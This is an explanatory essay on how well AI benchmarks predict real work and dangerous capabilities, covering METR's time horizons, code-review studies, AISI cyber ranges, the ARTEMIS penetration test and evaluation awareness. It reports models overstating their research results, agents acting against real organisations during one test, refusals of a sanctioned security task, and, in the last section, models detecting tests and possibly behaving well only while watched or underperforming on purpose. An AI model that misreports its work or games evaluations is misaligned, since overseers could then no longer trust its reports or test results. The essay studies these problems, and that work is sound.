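Kwa and colleagues list several ways METR's tasks are easier than real work. A program scores each task, which leaves less room for open-ended answers. The task's environment changes little unless the agent changes it, there are no other agents to work with or against, and a single mistake rarely causes the agent to fail.

They turned these differences into 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors. Two contractors and a researcher then rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, giving a task one point for each factor that applied:

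| Aspect of the task | Factors that make it messier |
|---|---|
| Origin | It comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified; it involves an unusual constraint |
| Surroundings | They change on their own; several things need coordinating in real time; an opponent exploits weak moves |
| Mistakes | Starting again is difficult; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely; a limited resource can run out |
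| Feedback | There is no ready way to check an answer partway through; it is hard to tell what the agent's own actions caused |
| Scoring | It isn't fully automatic; some of the criteria are unstated; the result has to serve a purpose that the instructions only imply |
| Demands on the agent | It has to seek out information; it has to modify itself or build its own tools; it has to improve its own general ability |

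For example, a task might ask for a small language model with a certain accuracy. A model could meet those requirements and still be useless because it takes a minute to produce each word.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half.

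The main weakness of this experiment is its narrow range of scores. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. If each point lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points across the whole scale, a task scoring 12 would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average METR task of the same length. For most models that would be below zero, so the relationship can't stay linear, and the data don't show what happens at higher scores.

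The researchers also chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. They weren't always right. In one task, people and agents had to find a fact in a folder of documents. The researchers made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and no longer saying which report held the answer. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name as given in the instructions, found nothing because the file's spelling was slightly different, and guessed.

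### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same experiment. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because the messier half is closer to real software engineering.

That score is low partly because METR's messier tasks also tend to take longer, and it covers only models released up to early 2025. By March 2026, the best model could do nearly everything in METR's enlarged collection except the very long tasks, so it could presumably do most of the moderately messy ones too. Witkin's point still applies to work messier than anything METR had included.

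Witkin argues that the errors are unlikely to be the same for every task, in reply to defenders of the graph, who often say its trend would survive even if every human time were wrong by the same factor. Memorised answers, for example, would raise scores on some tasks and leave others unaffected. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks used in the time-horizon study and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions.

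The error in the human times could also vary with task length. Witkin suspects that people with exactly the right expertise would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose that whenever METR's recorded times rise tenfold, such experts' times rise only fivefold. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings and a fivefold increase is 2.3, so a doubling time of seven months would really be ten months. Progress would be slower than METR says but still exponential.

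On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as proof that the human times are too long. But if the times for short tasks are the most inflated, correcting them would widen the range of task times and make the trend steeper. Witkin also thinks hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly, despite bonuses for speed. Kwa and colleagues instead believe their pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to another task.

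ErnestScribbler recalculated the doubling time and found that uncertainty in the human times hardly affects it. That answers the complaint that METR's confidence intervals ignored this uncertainty, but it can't rule out an error that grows or shrinks with task length. Witkin is right that we can learn little from a horizon in hours about what "humans" in general can do, and that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. But Witkin's further claim, that no meaningful conclusion can be drawn from the graph, is too strong. A reader of the article objected that the graph clearly contains some information and asked Witkin for specific predictions about where the trend would fail. Testing code that someone might actually use is a better way to settle that question than arguing about the graph.

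### Code that passes its tests

A computer usually scores programming tasks by running tests on the finished code. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, comes with documentation and new tests, and fits the rest of the project.

METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It took 18 real tasks from two of the open-source projects in its first developer trial and gave them to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests maintainers had written for the original fix 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the code by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it was. Even the code that passed had problems such as missing tests, missing documentation or poor formatting.

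The merge rate of 0% understated how much the agent could help. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 78 minutes for a person to do the whole task. If a developer fixed the 38% that passed and did the rest from scratch, the average would fall from 78 minutes to about 58, not counting the time needed to tell the two groups apart. The test score of 38% still overstated how much work the agent could finish, since none of the code that passed could be merged as it was.

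The 2025 study was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. (PRs are pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code.) The changes were solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

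METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much their verdicts vary. METR therefore reported AI results relative to 68%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the tests. They also seemed to improve more slowly by the maintainers' judgments, though METR considers that result only suggestive.

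This is better evidence against automatic scores than the messiness experiment, because both standards apply to the same code. It still isn't a full test of agents at work, because these agents got only one attempt, while a human contributor whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, withdrew its support in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that in nearly 60% of them, faults in the tests or the description could stop a good solution from passing. It also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. Memorized solutions and code that no maintainer would accept can therefore raise a score, while tests that reject correct answers can lower it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

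In October 2026, Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic compared models on it in November, and its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. That score isn't directly comparable to METR's "about half", which is a share of changes that had already passed the tests and comes from different models and problems. FrontierCode's score is closer to what a software company wants to know. Comparing how fast models' scores rise on FrontierCode and on older tests will be a good check on METR's claim that messiness affects the level of performance but not the trend.

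### Inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence on whether agents can do real work comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post on how agents affect its research, estimates how often they complete the tasks that its researchers hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates of success without anyone stepping in:

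| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks came from real work and weren't written to test AI, so agents had to deal with whatever mess came with them. But the set of tasks wasn't fixed, so researchers weren't delegating the same work in October as in March. They may have learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. They may also have delegated harder tasks of the same length, which would lower it. OpenAI can't separate these effects from improvements in the models.

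The method adds further uncertainty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September, explains how the company analysed its data up to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, the human times were estimates, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Leaving those out could matter a lot, because the outcomes of open-ended tasks are probably the hardest to establish. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

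Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). The overall rate of 46% is therefore a poor guide to how agents will do at any particular job.

A test score is also weak evidence of an agent's value. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the typical respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. METR's first developer trial is a reason to distrust such opinions, but an agent that fails half the time could still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot.

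Other companies' figures don't help much with checking OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, which is quite different from succeeding unaided on delegated tasks. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

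### Are benchmark forecasts a hundred times too high?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict popular forecasts based on METR's chart. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the start of September convert to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in METR's units. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the corresponding horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the one in Google's, so the real-world horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. Matching the index score to the particular model reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. The ratios for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114.

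Naam blames benchmark design, which favours tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. The code reviews support that explanation. But the ratios are meaningful only if the two kinds of horizon measure the same thing, and there are good reasons to think they don't.

Much of the gap could depend on whether the time estimates are for people who already know the code. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own researchers, who know the code already. If so, an hour in OpenAI's estimates represents far more work than an hour in METR's. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might take a skilled outsider between one and three and a half hours. That would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. These figures only roughly indicate the possible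 size of the effect, because the 5-to-18 range comes from a handful of problems in one organisation's code and nobody has timed outsiders on OpenAI's tasks.

The 80% standard also exaggerates the difference because some real tasks are impossible, as critics have pointed out to Naam. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a bug that no longer exists or to make an unworkable idea work. METR avoids this problem by checking that a person can complete each task.

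To see the effect, take an agent with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and add some tasks that nobody could do:

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 51 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 38 minutes | None |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

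OpenAI's figures for longer tasks make it possible to compare the two standards. Fitting METR's formula to each month's pair of success rates, and treating the tasks as taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two success rates are too few for a reliable curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the two to eight hours the data cover. Still, the 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and the 80% row also fits Naam's claim that the real-world horizon is growing slowly. In the same data, the 50% horizon grows only somewhat more slowly than in METR's November results, for which Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks, but something may have kept them from becoming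 reliable on short ones, perhaps that some tasks were impossible or badly explained.

The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison, 26.7 hours converted from another index, is also uncertain. METR's own November results put the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours, apparently at 50% reliability. In METR's original study, 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, which would make the 80% horizon here 7 to 10 hours.

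Comparing 50% horizons avoids most of these problems. A working week is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. This gap is large but within the range METR found between people who knew a project and people who didn't.

Naam is therefore right that forecasts taken directly from METR's chart overstate what a company can delegate to an agent without checking its work. For an employer who needs 80% reliability on unfiltered requests, OpenAI's figures are more relevant than METR's. The ratios of 100 or more are much weaker evidence about how capable the models are, because they combine differences in context, reliability and tasks.

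### Research without an answer key

Some recent tests use research problems, where it may be unclear what counts as a good result. In METR's November results, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weak at tasks that require judgment, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

But models are improving at this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably reach the bar without being one they would want to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because people have to judge each result and there are few results.

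Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars running their own experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of inventiveness.

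The human standard here is very high, because Epoch picked a method that had worked, and most researchers given the same budget would probably not have invented it either. The test shows that these models couldn't match a successful piece of research, but not that they did worse than a typical researcher would have. The overstated write-ups are more worrying for anyone who wants to delegate research, because they may mislead a manager who could have planned around a modest result.

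In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail, but the results suggest that agents can carry out experiments before they can produce research that a specialist would accept.

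Automatic scoring would miss this distinction. A program can check that an experiment ran, just as it can check that code passes a test, but it can't easily check whether the experiment was worth running or supports the conclusion.

### Missing context or missing judgment

Two explanations for the gap between tests and work fit much of this evidence. An agent may lack context, meaning what insiders know about a project and nobody has told it. Or it may lack judgment, meaning the ability to decide what is worth doing and whether a result is good enough. They lead to different predictions:

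| | If agents lack context | If agents lack judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled newcomers on the same task | Struggle about as much as agents | Do better than agents |
| Giving agents the project's records | Closes much of the gap | Helps little |
| Self-contained problems with no answer key | Agents do well | Agents still do badly |
| Longer tasks | The gap shrinks as agents learn the project | The gap grows as poor choices build up |

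METR's tests on its own code favour the context explanation, because agents did about as well as contractors' times would predict. But newcomers and agents can have similar success rates for different reasons. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than 90, and models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but couldn't cope with working in a large codebase. The models were from 2024, and current ones can handle far more code at once.

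Code reviews fit both explanations. An agent that formats its code wrongly may not know the project's rules, and telling it the rules should fix that. An agent that leaves out tests nobody mentioned has misjudged what a finished change should include, although a maintainer could also write a rule requiring tests.

The research tests support the judgment explanation. People did better than models at scoring philosophical arguments, which doesn't require inside knowledge of an organisation. Epoch's training problem was fairly self-contained too. Similarly, in Epoch's test of its own staff's work, Fable 5.1 still made a cluttered graphic after getting many examples of the house style.

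OpenAI's interviews with its researchers also suggest that agents lack judgment. The researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", even though the agents worked on the company's own projects. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But if judgment is what agents lack, the gap is already shrinking. The researchers said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

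A direct test would give the same real tasks to three groups: people who know the project, equally skilled people who don't, and agents. The newcomers and the agents would attempt some tasks with only the request and others with the project's full records. If the records helped both groups catch up with the people who know the project, the agents' main problem would be missing context, but if only the newcomers caught up, it would be poor judgment.

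How soon benchmark progress shows up at work depends partly on whether agents lack context or judgment. Companies can supply context without waiting for a better model, by giving agents access to documents, past decisions and colleagues, so agents could become much more useful while their test scores stayed the same. Judgment probably has to come from training. Developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make fast progress on mathematics and code that a computer can check. This method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

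## Human comparisons and realism in tests of dangerous capabilities

Flaws in a test's realism or its human comparison matter more when the test is for dangerous capabilities. A safety team that underestimates a model may help to release one that makes a deadly attack easier, while an employer who overestimates an agent wastes some time and money. Safety teams also can't run the most realistic test, which would be a real attack.

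### Thresholds set by human ability

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do before the company adds stronger safeguards or holds it back. Several of these thresholds refer to people. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both classed a model as high-risk if it could help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Their thresholds for AI research referred to the work of a junior researcher.

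The weapons threshold is about how much a model helps a person, which only an uplift study measures directly. The research threshold is about whether a model can do a particular job, so the natural evidence is a comparison with people who do it.

Human reference points are useful because a raw score doesn't show how dangerous a model is, and comparing the model only with earlier ones can be misleading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last while absolute capability rises to a dangerous level. Comparing models with humans, whose abilities change much more slowly, can make that rise visible.

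Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so companies also compare models' benchmark scores with experts' scores. The reasoning is that if a model knows as much as an expert, a novice could consult it instead of finding an expert. This assumes that the novice can ask the right questions, recognise the good answers and carry them out. The trial of medical chatbots gives good reason to doubt the first two, since users often left out important symptoms and picked the wrong suggestions.

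### Beating virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains questions about laboratory methods and why experiments have gone wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists averaged only about 22%, although each answered questions from their own speciality.

Matching experts to questions makes the baseline harder to beat, because a specialist in one kind of virus may know little about another. It also means the 22% combines results from many virologists who answered different questions, so no single virologist has a score comparable to that of a model, which answers all of them.

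Developers don't always give models the whole test either. Beam answered only 107 of the full version's 279 questions because the other 172 require images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that this result doesn't apply to the complete test. Comparing it with the virologists' 22% would mean comparing scores on different sets of questions.

Such a low baseline also makes it unclear what beating it means. If specialists get nearly four in five questions wrong in their own field, the questions may be very hard, or some of the official answers may be debatable. If the answers are debatable, a model could score well partly by agreeing with the people who wrote the test.

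Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on its own biology and chemistry questions. The experts in its human baseline scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology. But these experts had a doctorate or equivalent experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may never have grown a virus, so these baselines are weaker evidence about practical skill than a virologist's score would be.

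The main objection to all these tests is that answering questions is not the same as having laboratory skill. AISI agrees that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give, and it also tests whether models can write protocols and solve problems in the laboratory. The best evidence for the objection is Active Site's trial, in which novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it.

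The objection limits what a high score can prove, but a low score can still be informative. If a model knows little virology even when testers try hard to get its best performance, it probably can't guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Question sets are therefore better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. Once models score higher than experts, a developer needs other evidence that a model is safe, such as a laboratory trial or proof that its safeguards work.

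### Worse than an expert but cheap to copy

A human comparison can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an expert criminal can break into 60% of the company networks they try and needs a week for each. In ten weeks, the criminal gets into six. An AI agent succeeds only 5% of the time, but the criminal can run 500 copies of it, each against a different company, and get into 25.

The agent is far below expert level but does more damage than the expert. This matters most when the attacker doesn't care who the victims are, as with a gang that extorts any company that will pay. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets would still prefer the expert. Hundreds of failed attempts may also alert defenders, who can warn each other and fix the weakness.

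The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Copies of a model can advise many people at once, but each person still needs equipment, materials and enough skill to use them.

Models with downloadable weights are easier to copy, and their developers can't withdraw them after release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis in which open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten months. The open models were also much cheaper to run, and their safeguards were easy to bypass. AISI cautions that the analysis doesn't show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made later in the spring.

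Some sceptics think cybersecurity scores exaggerate the danger of AI models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it began a project costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of harm, but it is weaker evidence about what GPT-5.5 could do if misused, because companies usually release models with safeguards and criminals take time to adopt new tools.

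### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

AISI first tested models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that people use for training and competitions. Models became very good at them. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one that AISI said could take a human expert about 12 hours. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

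But a puzzle usually tests one skill, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

The Last Ones is a cyber range with 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

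A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which AISI presents as evidence that a model can improve notably without a new release. The increase from the earlier version's three successes is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance more than a third of the time. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence because no model had solved that range before.

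The 20 hours is an expert's rough estimate. METR thinks its own experts' estimates for software tasks are accurate to within a factor of four about 80% of the time. If AISI's estimate is equally uncertain, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. This uncertainty affects claims about how quickly the length of attacks that models can carry out is growing, but not whether a model completed the range.

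The token budget also affects the result. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and their performance was still improving at that limit. A failure therefore shows only that a model can't complete the task within that budget, and a government or a large criminal group might spend more.

In other ways the range was easier than a real attack. Its network was small and weakly defended, and the model began with access to it. Nobody was trying to stop the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. Finishing the range therefore doesn't show that a model could break into a bank.

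### Zero Energy

AISI designed a later range, Zero Energy, to address some of these weaknesses. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive research and has separate systems for its corporate, management and research networks. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. AISI hardened the network and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model had to take control of the research systems without instructions on how to do it.

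AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The figures below come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026):

| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
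| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts on this network, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The headline's five hours is well below the median, so it presumably refers to the fastest run.

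The range had automatic protection on its computers but no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. Staff monitoring the network would have had 15 hours or more in a typical run to notice the intruder and shut it out. The result doesn't show how often the models would succeed against a company with a good security team. It is more worrying for organisations where nobody checks the alerts. But active defence doesn't guarantee safety. In one series of experiments with AI defenders, attacking agents compromised a simulated company network in all ten attempts.

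AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test therefore doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside. AISI's earlier ranges deliberately started after the attacker had gained access, so the mistake made Zero Energy more like them than AISI intended.

The mistake doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed every time. The internal systems were also hardened, and the newer models got past them by doing original security research, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

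Some of the other differences from a real network made the test easier. A Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Other differences could have made the test easier or harder. The network had no real users or forgotten old machines, which can give an attacker a way in, but it was also much smaller and simpler than most companies' networks.

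The models might do better with a larger budget, a better scaffold or a person directing them. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public might not get the same help. AISI says the results show a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results aren't direct evidence of what a novice could do with them.

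Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tests the same model on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results also show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean that it can break into anything. The difficulty ratings are evidently a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for these models, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones and GPT-5.6 Sol's results barely varied across the first three levels.

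### ARTEMIS: ten professionals on a live network

AISI's ranges have human time estimates but no human attempts to compare with the models'. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten security professionals, who were paid $2,000 each, look for weaknesses in the same network. It was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in everyday use.

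The professionals agreed to spend at least ten hours on the task. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine and, with a few exceptions, got the same instructions. Most existing agents stopped early, some within 20 minutes. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

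The researchers scored each finding by adding points for technical complexity and severity. Severity ranged from one point for minor information to eight for a critical weakness. Complexity depended on how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E):

- D + E if the participant exploited it
- D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed that it existed

Suppose a critical weakness has a D of 4 and an E of 5. Exploiting it earns 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points, and confirming it earns 4 − 1 + 8 = 11.

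| | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 82% | 95.2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 96% | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring system gives more weight to complex findings than an ordinary security test would, but this doesn't explain the result. ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. Its main weakness was false alarms, whereas eight of the professionals submitted no invalid findings.

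GPT-5 beat half of the professionals with the ARTEMIS scaffold, two with Codex and none with CyAgent. Capture-the-flag challenges would not have shown this difference. On Cybench, a set of such challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think a good scaffold helps mainly with planning and keeping track of a long attack, which these challenges hardly require.

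Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because they refused the task. ARTEMIS used some of the same models and got no refusals. A safety team that had tested only Claude Code might have mistaken its model's refusal for an inability to hack.

The study is more realistic than a range in some ways but still has no real defence. University staff knew about the test and monitored it, so they weren't trying to catch an unknown intruder. Ten hours is also short for searching such a large network. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so its exact rank is uncertain, and the best professional had studied the university's public systems before the test began. (Realism can also put outsiders at risk, as when agents in an AISI test with internet access acted against real people and organisations.)

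Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, while a professional costs $60 an hour. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay for less than three hours of a professional's work at that rate. It seems very unlikely that a person could take over a hardened network with no planted weaknesses in that time. So even without a human baseline for Zero Energy, the model is probably much cheaper than a professional, at least where nobody is defending the network.

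### Reporting a human baseline, or its absence

Readers can make these judgments only if developers report how they ran their tests, and most reports leave out basic details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so nobody could check it against another.

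*STREAM (ChemBio)* is an attempt to improve this for benchmarks of chemical and biological danger. Its developers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. For each item, a developer can earn partial credit for the minimum or full credit for more detail:

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number, qualifications and fields | How the developer recruited them |
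| Results | A summary of their scores | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time limit and permitted resources | How the developer motivated people and how long they spent on a typical question |
| No human baseline: reason | A brief explanation | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No human baseline: alternative | Another way to interpret the score | Why that comparison is valid and what is uncertain about it |

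Under these rules, a developer that compared its model with the virologists' 22% would have to disclose that the experts answered only questions from their own specialities. Poorly motivated participants produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The standard also asks which safeguards were active, since a model's refusal can look like a lack of ability. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The standard grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could still get full marks if the developer described it in enough detail.

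A developer can give two main kinds of reason for not having a human baseline. The comparison may be infeasible because it would cost too much, break the law or be unsafe, for example if people would have to make a banned substance. Or it may be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or because weaker models already score far above experts. Developers can increasingly give the second reason in biology.

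They then need another reference point. A developer whose model is behind the frontier can compare it with a stronger model. For the most capable models, *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests asking experts what score would worry them. In its made-up example, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Experts can set such limits even for tests on which the model would outperform them. But they would be guessing how scores relate to real harm, and only studies of what people can do with the model's help could check those guesses.

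## Whether models behave in tests as they do in use

Safety teams also test what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to a user or breaks a rule to finish a task. These tests have an extra need for realism, because a model that recognises a test of honesty can be honest only for as long as the test lasts. In a cyber range, by contrast, the model still has to find a way into the network even if it knows the network is simulated.

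Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. On skill tests, a model could also underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

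### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

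The best model scored 0.83 overall at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. People did better on the same task, scoring 0.92 overall. The tests of the time were evidently artificial enough for both to recognize.

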